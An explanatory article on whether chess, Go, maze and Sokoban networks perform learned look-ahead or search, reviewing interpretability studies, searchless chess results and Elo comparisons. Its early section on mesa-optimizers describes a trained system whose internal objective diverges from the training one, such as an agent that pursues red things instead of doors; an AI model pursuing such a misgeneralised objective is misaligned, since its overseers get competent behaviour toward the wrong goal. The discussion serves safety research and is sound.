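# Learned look-ahead in chess and Go networks, and what it says about search in language models

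## What is learned search, and where was it first found?

Learned search is a procedure that a neural network develops during training, without anyone programming it, in which it considers several possible courses of action, compares them and chooses one. Chess programs have searched since the early days of computing, but people wrote those procedures by hand. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers until the network's outputs are good, and researchers have to work out afterwards what procedure the trained network carries out.

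Researchers have found procedures of this kind, or close to it, in small networks that solve mazes and box-pushing puzzles. They disagree about whether the large language models behind today's chatbots contain anything similar. Chess and Go networks lie between the two in size, with tens to hundreds of millions of parameters, compared with about one million in the best-understood puzzle networks. Their developers mostly built them to win rather than to be studied, and anyone with a strong engine can check their moves.

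Such a network receives a position and produces a good move in one forward pass (a single run from input to output through a fixed number of layers). The question is whether the computation in between works through future moves or adds up many rules about what good moves tend to look like.

### One position, several ways to find the move

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied this question in Leela Chess Zero ("Leela"), the strongest chess engine built around a neural network, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. In one of their puzzles, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A "move" here is one player's turn, so the rook move is the 3rd move. The whole sequence is the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides.

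A heuristic judges the present position from its features, without working through future moves. For example, a player can spot a knight fork, where a knight attacks two pieces at once, and know that it often wins one of them without calculating anything. In the puzzle, a heuristic against leaving pieces where pawns can take them counts against the knight move. But the network might have learned another heuristic that favours the move, if its training games included enough positions where a player gave up a knight near a hemmed-in king with a rook close by.

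Look-ahead means that the network represents a future move, here the rook's arrival on h4, and uses that representation to choose the present move. Learned search would also require the network to represent at least one rival line, such as a knight retreat and Black's answer to it, and to choose by comparing where the lines lead. In external search, the traditional method, a program around the network plays out moves on its own board, runs the network on the positions it reaches and combines the results. The network plays searchless chess when moves are chosen from its outputs alone, without such a program. An observer can't tell which of these took place just from seeing the knight move to g6.

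Researchers use the word "planning" for both look-ahead and search, which makes the two easy to confuse. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes having a plan from searching. It defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, which a network can have without ever having considered an alternative. Search means generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value.

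The strictest notion comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible parameter settings. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". The definition depends on a system's internal structure, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer. It keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it runs no search, because its designer already did the searching. A chess network made up entirely of heuristics would not be an optimizer either, however elaborate those heuristics were.

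Mesa-optimizers matter for safety because their objectives may differ from the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It could learn the objective of reaching red things instead, and in a maze with blue doors it would then navigate competently to the wrong place.

The definition requires strong evidence. Researchers must show that the network represents at least two lines of play and chooses between them using a score that it also represents. Finding a future move in the activations is not enough. Chess networks do have an output that estimates who is winning, but it doesn't count as this score because it rates the current position for an outside program to use, whereas the definition requires a score that the network applies to its own options.

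### What happens in a forward pass

The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer, the design that also underlies language models. A transformer handles its input as a set of tokens. In a language model these are words or pieces of words; in Leela they are the 64 squares of the board. For each token the network keeps a list of numbers, the activations, and a stack of layers updates these lists in turn. Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, with weights that depend on the contents of both ends, and a layer usually runs several attention heads side by side, each with a pattern of its own. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. In the standard scheme both parts add their results to what was already there:

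$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the list of activations for position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a$ is the contribution of attention, and $m$ is the contribution of the feed-forward part. This running sum is called the residual stream. Later layers can use what earlier layers added to it, so researchers look there for intermediate results.

Leela has 15 layers, so anything resembling search in one forward pass has to fit into 15 successive rounds of attention, most likely by doing a lot in parallel. A hand-written search, by contrast, can run for as long as time allows. Two other designs appear below. In a convolutional network, each square updates its activations from nearby squares through a small grid of weights, called the kernel. A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly and carries its activations over from one time step to the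 next.

### How a policy network comes to imitate a search

Leela follows the method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go starting from only the rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). AlphaZero's network has two outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability, and the value estimates the outcome of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Researchers usually call these the policy network and the value network, even when, as here, the two share most of their layers.

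An external program, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), uses both. It simulates many continuations from the current position. At each step, it favors moves that it has rarely tried, that the policy rates as likely, and that led to good values in earlier simulations. When a simulation reaches the edge of the explored tree, the value network rates the position there, and the program averages that rating into the value of each move that led to it. After the simulations, the program counts how often it tried each move available in the current position. It converts these counts to proportions, which form a distribution $\pi$, and picks its move from that distribution. The search is selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for the conventional engine Stockfish.

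The same search supplies the training signal. AlphaZero plays against itself and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the final result of the game, $v$ the value output and $p$ the policy output. The first term pulls the value towards the result that actually occurred. The second pulls the policy towards the visit counts of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the same arrangement for Leela: the policy learns from the normalised visit counts at the root of the search, the value from the final outcome.

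The second term is a case of distillation, training a network to reproduce the outputs of another system. In the knight puzzle, MCTS can play out the sacrifice, reach the mate and give most of its visits to knight to g6. Training then pushes the policy network to give that move a high probability without playing out any moves. The network is therefore pushed to anticipate what a look-ahead would find, but only its output affects this term. A heuristic that predicts the visit counts equally well gets the same loss, so one cannot infer learned search from the fact that the teacher was a search program.

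### Probes and activation patching

To tell the possibilities apart, researchers have to look inside the network, and they have two main tools. One is a probe, a small classifier, often linear, that they train to read a given piece of information from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the information is there in readable form, unless the probe is powerful enough to compute the answer itself. To check for this, researchers usually train the same probe on the raw input and see how much worse it does. A more serious limit is that the network may contain the information without using it.

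Activation patching addresses that. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, takes one activation from the second run and inserts it into the first. If the output changes a lot, that activation carried information the output depended on. Jenner and colleagues use a chess puzzle and a "corrupted" copy that differs in one small detail, such as an added pawn. They choose details that change Leela's preferred move but hardly affect a weaker network, hoping to isolate whatever the stronger network does beyond simple pattern-matching. They measure the effect in log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a move with probability $p$. A fall of 1.5 in log odds lowers a move's probability from 50% to about 18%.

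Ablation and steering are common methods related to patching. Ablation sets an activation to zero or to its average. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations, often one taken from a probe, to see whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly.

### A transformer that climbs trees

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, give the most complete account of a multi-step procedure in a small transformer. Their network has 1.2 million parameters and six layers, each with one attention head. Each problem is a branching tree of 16 nodes. The input lists the tree's edges in shuffled order, then the goal, which is always a "leaf" (an end point of the tree), and then the root. The network must output the path from root to goal one node at a time. It learned to do this by predicting the next node on 150,000 example trees, and it gave the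 entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 trees it had not seen.

The early steps are the hard ones. At the root, the network must output the correct child, but the list doesn't show which child is correct. That depends on a route of several edges, which the network traces backwards within one forward pass.

1. The first layer binds each edge together. For an edge from A to B, the attention head copies the identity of A to the position of B. A probe at that position identifies the edge with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.11 before this layer and 1.00 after it. The goal also arrives at the last position of the input, where the answer has to appear.
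2. In the following layers, "deduction heads" climb the tree. Each one looks for the edge whose child is the node it has reached, and fetches the parent. That takes the network up one level per layer, or five edges in all.
3. For longer paths, the same climb runs at several other positions in parallel, starting from other nodes. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens; their own contents are spare, so they can serve as working memory. Later layers join overlapping pieces. If the last position holds the route B–C–G and a register holds A–E–B, the network can combine them into A–E–B–C–G.
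4. When that fails too, a heuristic takes over. The last two layers raise the probability of the current node's children and lower that of leaves, which gives an informed guess on long paths.

The causal evidence is strong. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that shared only the node the head was supposed to fetch. If their account is right, this swap should make no difference, and the network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges. Patching the register tokens had no effect on paths of up to four edges, little effect at five and a large effect beyond that, which is where the network should need them on this account. Brinkmann and colleagues described the algorithm itself, and few later studies of larger networks have come close to doing so.

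This is look-ahead by the definitions above, since the network represents later nodes and uses them to choose the present one. But each node in a tree has only one parent, so there is only one path back from the goal, and the network does not compare or score alternatives. The task also gives the network the goal. A chess position has no marked square to reason backwards from, and a vast number of final positions would count as a win. Brinkmann and colleagues say that their result does not support claims about general reasoning in transformers, and that it is unclear whether language models use similar mechanisms. Their task also uses different tokens for a node as parent and as child, which ordinary text does not do.

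Later theoretical work shows that a small number of layers does not by itself rule out deep look-ahead, at least where the input spells out the whole graph. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a construction with $k$ layers that looks $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, and proves that training can find it if the examples spell out intermediate steps in a suitable way. Six layers would give nine steps, and fifteen would give 4,097, compared with about 15 at one level per layer. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies shallow transformers that solve Brinkmann's tree task by writing out their steps, using longer outputs in place of more layers. In chess, the input does not spell out the graph, so the network has to work out which positions follow from which.

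### Mazes: a map without a visible search

A maze without loops is also a tree, but the best-known result on mazes concerns how networks represent the maze, not how they find a route through it. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on mazes written as text. Each text gave a shuffled list of connected cells, a start, a target and then the solution, which the network learned to predict token by token. They examined two networks, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) had already found that transformers with fewer than 10 million parameters can solve such mazes, and that their internal geometry reflects the layout of the grid.

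Spies and colleagues decoded individual connections. Attention heads in the first layer combine information about the two cells of each connection at the separator that follows them in the text. To isolate this combined information, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. In one of the two transformers, a single feature stood for each connection, such as a passage between two particular cells. When the researchers used these features to switch a connection on, the network often drew a path through a passage that the input did not contain. Switching connections off worked less reliably, and in the other transformer it failed because the test needed longer inputs than that network could handle.

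This is good evidence that the networks use an internal map, which any look-ahead would need. It reveals little about what the later layers do with the map, and they may not compare routes. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a small recurrent network from the research group FAR AI that learned on 9×9 mazes and also handled a 33×33 one. Judging from its outputs over successive iterations, the network marks dead ends, spreads the marks back to the nearest junction and repeats until only the solution remains, without ever comparing candidate paths. The author calls it "technically a learned optimizer", since it can connect any two points, but a very limited one.

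### Plans in a box-pushing agent

Sokoban is closer to chess in that a bad move can be impossible to undo. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid and cannot pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there. Most of the research concerns one design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019. It is a convolutional recurrent network, and the version FAR AI released has 1.29 million parameters. Its three layers run three times for every action, giving nine layers of sequential computation, and its activations carry over from one action to the next.

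The network learns only from rewards: +10 for finishing a level, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for every step. It has no example solutions and no built-in model of the game. The trained agent nonetheless behaves as though it plans. If the experimenter holds it still for six steps at the start of a level, its success rate goes up by 4.7%.

Bush and colleagues trained such an agent on 250 million steps of play and used probes to look for plans. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Linear probes on the activations at that square alone were far more accurate than probes on the raw board. The predictions, drawn as arrows, mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent develops several routes at a time over successive rounds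 of computation, extending them forward from boxes and backward from targets. In some levels, a longer route replaces one that runs into an obstacle. When the agent has to stand still for five steps, the decoded plan becomes a more accurate prediction of its later actions.

Bush and colleagues then steered the agent in hand-made levels that had a short route and a long route. When they added the probe's vectors for "never" along the short route and for the first step of the long route, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in about 30%. Steering the routes of boxes worked less often, from 56% of cases in the first layer to 81% in the third. So the agent acts on the decoded plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker because it rests on examples that the researchers chose and described.

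Taufeeque and colleagues, working on FAR AI's copy of the agent in 2024, were more doubtful on that point. They could predict the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The agent sometimes walks in circles before committing itself, and the decoded plan changes 60% faster while it does so. But they found no sign of a separate value for each plan, and the benefit of extra time did not track the number of positions a standard search algorithm would have to expand. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating and evaluating several plans.

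Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that probes are hardly necessary, because 59 of its 96 channels record future movement directly. Each channel is a grid of activations laid over the board, and a high value in a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will go right from that square. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step, the rate of solved levels fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Editing the channels for box movement redirected the agent in 86% of trials.

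With the plan in plain sight, they could follow its construction.

- Kernels that respond to boxes, targets and the agent place the first activations on the squares next to them.
- Other kernels extend these fragments one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a fragment, erase its last stretch and let a different continuation grow, which amounts to backtracking. When the researchers forced the values at a wall to be positive, the network drew its plan straight through the wall.
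- Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains. After the researchers cut those connections, both routes stayed active.

They found the same main components in four further networks that they trained from different random starts. They also used their account of how the network works to extend its abilities. By scaling up the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4, they enabled a network trained only on 10×10 boards to solve a 40×40 level. That level is far out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so a network relying only on memorised patterns would be unlikely to solve it.

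This is much closer to search than what the tree-climbing transformer does, because alternatives exist side by side in the network and something selects among them. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present the agent as proof that mesa-optimizers which act in an environment exist, but their case is weakest on the objective. The activation that represents a step also serves as its rating, positive near targets and negative near obstacles, and a finished plan gets no separate score. These ratings don't include the penalty of 0.1 per step. The agent prefers short routes only because they link up first, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer of two paths. Such activations are at least loosely an "explicitly represented" objective in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, though a stricter reading of the phrase might exclude them. FAR AI's earlier post *Pacing outside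 the box*, which introduced the agent as a mesa-optimizer to study, warned that the agent may not behave as a utility maximizer.

This planning probably doesn't depend entirely on recurrence, which Leela lacks. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent without recurrent layers, though they studied that agent in much less detail.

### From puzzles to games to language

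Jenner and colleagues raise an objection to extrapolating from such cases: researchers trained these networks to study them, on tasks that a single simple algorithm can solve. Chess has no such algorithm. The Leela network in which they report look-ahead has 109 million parameters, and newer ones are larger. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a transformer with 191 million parameters and a convolutional network with 195 million, trained on games from an earlier Leela training run. Language models are one to three orders of magnitude larger. The family in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) ranges from 1.3 billion to 220 billion parameters, and its two smallest models trained on a text collection of 4 trillion tokens.

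Language models differ from maze and chess networks in more than size. To look for a future move inside a network, a researcher has to know which move to look for. A maze has one solution, and a chess engine can supply the principal variation, but most tasks people give a language model have no such reference sequence.

| Network | Parameters | Training signal | Input | Is the right answer known? |
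|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree path-finding transformer | 1.2 million | Next node of the correct path | List of edges, goal and root | Yes, there is one path |
| Sokoban agent (DRC) | 1.29 million | Rewards for boxes on targets and finished levels | Picture of the grid | Solutions are easy to check; a level may have several |
| Maze transformers | About 19 million | Next token of the correct path | List of connections, start and target | Yes, there is one path |
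| Go networks of the AlphaZero type | Tens of millions | Visit counts of a search; game results | Board position | Often, through deeper search |
| Leela, network with reported look-ahead | 109 million | Visit counts of a search; game results | Board position, one token per square | Yes for forced mates; otherwise through a strong engine |
| Newer Leela networks | 191 and 195 million | Games from an earlier training run | Current position and the seven before it | As for the older Leela network |
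| Language models | 1.3 to 220 billion in the family above | Next token of text | Text | Seldom, outside mathematics, code and games |

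## How strong are chess networks without search, and does strength imply search inside?

Having a chess network play without a search program shows how much of the search its own computation can replace. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this at a large scale. They trained transformers to approximate Stockfish 16, a conventional engine that relies on deep search, and then had the transformers play without tree search. The paper has two versions, from February and October 2024, and some of the figures differ between them.

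### Copying Stockfish's judgement

The training positions came from 10 million games on the website Lichess, most of them between humans of widely varying strength. The games supplied only positions, so the players' choices of move didn't matter. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position, estimating the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion "action values", which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 8,680 days. Ruoss and colleagues released the data as ChessBench.

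Stockfish gives its judgement in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A standard formula turns a score of $c$ centipawns into a winning chance:

$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

An advantage of one pawn converts to a win percentage of 59%, and an advantage of three pawns to 75%. Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the networks to predict the right bin, much as a language model predicts the next token. The input is the position written as 77 characters, with almost no information about earlier moves. They trained three main networks, with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters.

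### Three ways to get a move out of a network

The researchers compared three training targets, each with its own loss (the quantity that training reduces) and its own rule for choosing a move. Below, $s$ is the position, $a$ is a legal move, and $z$ is the bin that contains Stockfish's estimate.

In **action-value prediction**, the network receives a position together with one move and predicts how good that move is. The player picks the move with the highest expected value:

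$$L = -\log P_\theta(z \mid s, a), \qquad \hat a = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}_{P_\theta(z \mid s,a)}[z]$$

In **state-value prediction**, the network only rates positions. A program makes each legal move in turn, shows the network the resulting position $s'$, and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off:

$$L = -\log P_\theta(z \mid s), \qquad \hat a = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{P_\theta(z \mid s')}[z]$$

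In **behavioural cloning**, the network predicts Stockfish's favourite move $a^{SF}$ directly:

$$L = -\log P_\theta(a^{SF} \mid s), \qquad \hat a = \arg\max_a P_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Only the last of these chooses a move in a single forward pass. The state-value player evaluates every position one move ahead. Ruoss and colleagues concede that this may count as a one-step search, so they use "without search" only for the other two.

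Their strongest player uses action values and runs the network once for every legal move, typically 20 or more forward passes per turn. No program plays the moves out, so the network itself must compute what each move leads to. Ordinary code outside the network then compares the scores and picks the move with the highest. Learned search, as defined earlier, requires the network to compare its options internally, and this player could reach any rating without its network doing so.

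The choice of training target made a large difference. With 9 million parameters and the same 1 million games, the action-value player solved 83.3% of a set of puzzles, the state-value player 77.5% and the cloning player 65.7%. The action-value player beat the state-value player mostly because it had more data, since each position yields about 30 action values and only one state value. When Ruoss and colleagues gave every network 40 million examples, those two players were equally strong, but the cloning player remained about 250 rating points behind. They suspect that the single best move carries too little information, and that training on a full distribution over moves would close most of the gap. It may instead be harder to weigh all the moves in one pass than to rate them one at a time, and their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

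### What an Elo rating measures

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, the expected score of A per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A player's expected score is 50% against an opponent with an equal rating, 64% with a lead of 100 points, and 91% with a lead of 400 points. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players who have faced the same opponents. For example, the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied is rated above 2600 on Lichess but much lower in DeepMind's tournament.

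The 270-million-parameter network has the same problem in an extreme form. It reached a rating of 2895 in 174 games of blitz (fast chess) against humans on Lichess, but 2299 in 228 games mostly against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations. Humans rarely play bots on Lichess, so the two groups' ratings may have drifted apart. Humans also tend to resign lost positions, while many bots play on and sometimes avoid losing. Finally, the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which other engines exploit more severely than humans do.

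Chess masters who reviewed the network's games found that it usually lost to bots because of a single tactical blunder. In one game, its bishop took a pawn on h3. White replied by pushing a pawn from g3 to g4, which opened the third rank to the white queen, and the queen then took the bishop. The refutation is only three moves long, counting each player's turn, so the network doesn't reliably check the consequences of a capture that far ahead.

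The puzzle results were better. Ruoss and colleagues used 10,000 Lichess puzzles and counted one as solved only if the player found every move of the solution. The largest network solved 95.4% in the revised paper and 93.5% in the first version. Memorization can't explain this, since only 1.33% of the starting positions appear in the training data. But the network gets the new position after each of the opponent's replies, so it can solve a long puzzle without working out the whole line at the start.

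The same comparison included a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which received the full game record as text. It solved 66.5% of the puzzles and reached a rating of 1755 against bots on Lichess. AlphaZero's policy network, trained only on 44 million chess games, solved 61.0% without search.

### How much is left for a search to do

In the revised paper, Leela's policy network alone has a tournament rating of 2292, almost level with the 270-million-parameter network. The same Leela network with 400 MCTS simulations per move has a rating of 2858. The gap of 566 points gives

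$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-566/400}} \approx 0.96$$

so the version with search should score about 96% against the version without it. AlphaZero's older and smaller network gained even more from 400 simulations in the first version's tournament, going from 1620 to 2502.

The Leela network that Ruoss and colleagues used was almost certainly a transformer, although they describe it as convolutional. They took the "Large" network of the T82 series from the Leela project's download page. Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* lists one network of that series, T82-768x15x24h, and Jenner and colleagues give the same name and the same page for the transformer they studied. The "24h" stands for 24 attention heads per layer, which a purely convolutional network would not have. The mistake probably arose because the download page gives the sizes of all its networks under "Filters" and "Blocks", which are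 terms for convolutional networks.

The 566 points therefore apply to the network in which Jenner and colleagues report look-ahead, except that they trained their copy further so that it could do without earlier positions. Adding a 400-position search helps the network enormously, so one forward pass leaves most of that search's work undone. This limits how deep or reliable any internal search can be, but it doesn't rule one out, because a network that examined two or three lines a few moves deep would also gain a great deal from a search of hundreds of positions.

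### Do more layers buy more look-ahead?

If a transformer searches step by step across its layers, a deeper network should be able to search further. To test this, Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks of different depths, keeping the number of parameters constant by making the deeper ones narrower.

| Layers | Puzzles solved, first version | Puzzles solved, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.3% | 54.7% |
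| 4 | 76.2% | 40.5% |
| 8 | 81.3% | 79.5% |
| 16 | 80.4% | 81.3% |
| 32 | not tested | 79.5% |

In both versions, the gains stop at about eight layers. The poor result at four layers appears only in the revised version, and probably reflects one bad training run more than an effect of depth.

The writer Gwern, commenting on a post about the work of Jenner and colleagues, read this levelling-off as a limit on internal look-ahead. He thought it fit the short look-ahead found in Leela, and took it as a sign that ordinary training has trouble producing deeper planning in a network whose layers all have separate weights. A search repeats the same operation many times, and such a network would have to learn that operation separately in every layer. He proposed training chess networks that reuse the same weights in each layer, to see whether they look further ahead. He also thought a network should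 be able to follow several lines of play in parallel, and suggested looking for signs of this.

This reading is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it. The deeper networks were also narrower, which left less room at each square or character to store intermediate results and may have cancelled out the benefit of depth. The networks were also small and trained on a tenth of the games. The main networks with 136 million and 270 million parameters have the same width, but the smaller has eight layers and the larger has 16. The larger is 75 points stronger in the first version's tournament, which gives it an expected score of 61% against the smaller. Depth may still help at that size, although the number of parameters also doubled. Even a clear ceiling at eight layers would not show what the layers below it were doing, because a network that combines simple features into more complex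 ones also needs several layers and stops improving at some point.

### The dispute over "grandmaster-level"

Soon after the paper appeared, the term "grandmaster-level" in its title drew objections. In the online post *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, Arjun pointed out that a grandmaster needs a rating of 2500 from FIDE, the international chess federation, and that Lichess ratings run perhaps 200 to 300 points higher. By that estimate, a Lichess rating of 2900 might only just correspond to grandmaster strength, and one of 2300 could mean a FIDE rating of about 2000. The human opponents were also an unusual group, because people have to seek out a bot on Lichess to play it. Arjun noted that DeepMind had recruited masters to comment on the network's style but reported no games against them.

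The DeepMind researchers replied under the post that their bot had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz. They said it had played 365 games against humans, from beginners to grandmasters, and lost only 2. They had not published the games against grandmasters, partly for legal reasons and partly because a meaningful result needs many games. Arjun accepted this and added a correction at the top of the post. Another reader, who plays on Lichess, wrote that a rating of 2900 there is certainly grandmaster strength, since most grandmasters have blitz ratings between 2600 and 2800.

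These replies do not answer one objection. A reader observed that a player without tree search gets no stronger with more time, whereas a human does. A blitz rating therefore overstates how well the network would do against humans in slower games, and the label should at least say "blitz". Ruoss and colleagues write that they did not measure its strength under official tournament conditions.

The bot also had help from Stockfish in winning positions. Stockfish reports a forced mate as a number of moves, and the researchers mapped all such reports to a winning chance of 100%. The network was therefore not trained to prefer a mate in three to a mate in five, and could switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. To prevent this, the bot consulted Stockfish whenever its five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, and if Stockfish agreed, it played Stockfish's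 choice. This hardly changes the conclusion about strength, because it affects only games that are already won, but an external search did sometimes choose the moves of a player described as searchless. The network's failure to finish won games is little evidence about whether it looks ahead, because its training labels gave every forced mate the same value.

Several readers asked why the paper left out Leela, whose developers had been training transformers for some time. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) followed within weeks. It tested Leela networks on 1,000 hard Lichess puzzles and found that the newest ones solved more of them than DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network. Leela's newest policy network did better with one forward pass per move than DeepMind's network with one pass for every legal move. The comparison was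 rough, because the Leela team took DeepMind's numbers from a chart in the paper and could not be sure of using the same puzzles. DeepMind's revised paper then added Leela to its tournament, with the results given above.

### Leela's architecture and Chessformer

Leela's early networks were convolutional, like AlphaZero's, and passed information between neighboring squares. Information about a piece on h8 therefore needed at least seven steps to reach a1, a distance a bishop can cross in one move. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) describes how the project replaced this design. Its first transformer, in 2022, was about as strong as its best convolutional network with less than half the parameters. By February 2024 the fourth version, BT4, was 270 points stronger when both played from the policy output alone, and it needed about 40% less computation per position.

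*Chessformer*, published in May 2026, gives the fullest account of the design. It has three main parts:

- **Squares as tokens.** As in the older Leela transformer, each token is one square of the board. Ruoss and colleagues' network also has a token for each square, but it reads them as a one-dimensional line of text, with extra tokens for details such as castling rights.
- **Geometric attention bias.** To the usual attention score between two squares, Chessformer adds a second term that depends on the whole position: $e_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d} + b_{ij}$. Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors computed from squares $i$ and $j$, and $d$ is their length. To obtain the bias $b_{ij}$, the network compresses the position into a short vector and uses it to mix a set of learned templates. One attention head follows many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mostly king moves late in the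 game.
- **A source-destination policy head.** The network computes one vector for each square as the start of a move and another for each square as its end. The score of a move is the scaled product of the two, which gives a 64 × 64 table of moves, with promotions handled separately.

The last of these parts helps researchers look for internal look-ahead. The network must place information about its chosen move on the squares where that move begins and ends, so researchers can guess that it stores future moves in the same way. Jenner and colleagues started from that guess.

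In a comparison of small networks with 4 million parameters, the attention bias added 83 rating points over a simple encoding of each square's position. The full network has 191 million parameters and reaches a rating of 2374 when it plays from its policy output in a single pass. It reaches 2466 when a program tries every legal move and picks the position that the value output rates best. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) had reported policy and value ratings of 2347 and 2385, respectively, for an earlier network of the same family with 243 million parameters. It describes the value player as emulating a search of depth 1.

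The table collects results from three sets of games. They are roughly comparable because each fixes the rating of the 270-million-parameter network at 2299.

| Player | How it chooses | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy | One forward pass | 1620 | 61.0% |
| AlphaZero, value | One pass per legal move | 1853 | 82.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | External search | 2502 | 95.8% |
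| Ruoss and colleagues, 9 million parameters | One pass per legal move | 2007 | 85.5% |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 136 million | One pass per legal move | 2224 | 92.1% |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million | One pass per legal move | 2299 | 93.5% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | External search | 2706 | 99.1% |
| Monroe and Chalmers, 6 million, policy | One forward pass | 2105 | 65.3% |
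| Leela, convolutional, 195 million, policy | One forward pass | 2096 | 82.1% |
| Leela, convolutional, 195 million, value | One pass per legal move | 2168 | 92.5% |
| Chessformer, 191 million, policy | One forward pass | 2374 | 93.5% |
| Chessformer, 191 million, value | One pass per legal move | 2466 | 97.2% |

In a single pass, the Chessformer policy is 75 points stronger than the best network of Ruoss and colleagues and uses about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move. It is also much clearer evidence of strong play without search than was available in 2024, because no outside program compares the moves, so any comparison would have to happen inside the network.

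The gain carries over when external search is switched on. *Chessformer* reports an improvement of more than 100 points over Leela with its older convolutional network. By comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points under similar conditions in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17. Leela with a Chessformer network won Cup 11 of the Top Chess Engine Championship, beating Stockfish in the final, and also won Swiss tournaments 6 and 7, in which Stockfish competed. These results depend on both the network and the search, so we can't infer from them what one forward pass can do.

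### Why a rating cannot settle the matter

Some researchers have drawn conclusions about how these networks work from how well they play. Jenner, looking back on the project in the post mentioned above, recalls being fairly convinced that any network as strong as Leela's had to do something resembling search. Ruoss and colleagues conclude from their results that large transformers are a tool for approximating algorithms in general, and more than "mere" recognisers of statistical patterns. This reasoning is natural, because strong humans and hand-written engines look ahead, chess positions are far too numerous to memorise, and the networks play well in positions they have never seen.

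But Stockfish's search only supplied the answers, and heuristics that gave the same answers would do equally well in training, as in Leela's training on visit counts. Performance on new positions rules out plain memorisation but not heuristics, which also apply to new positions.

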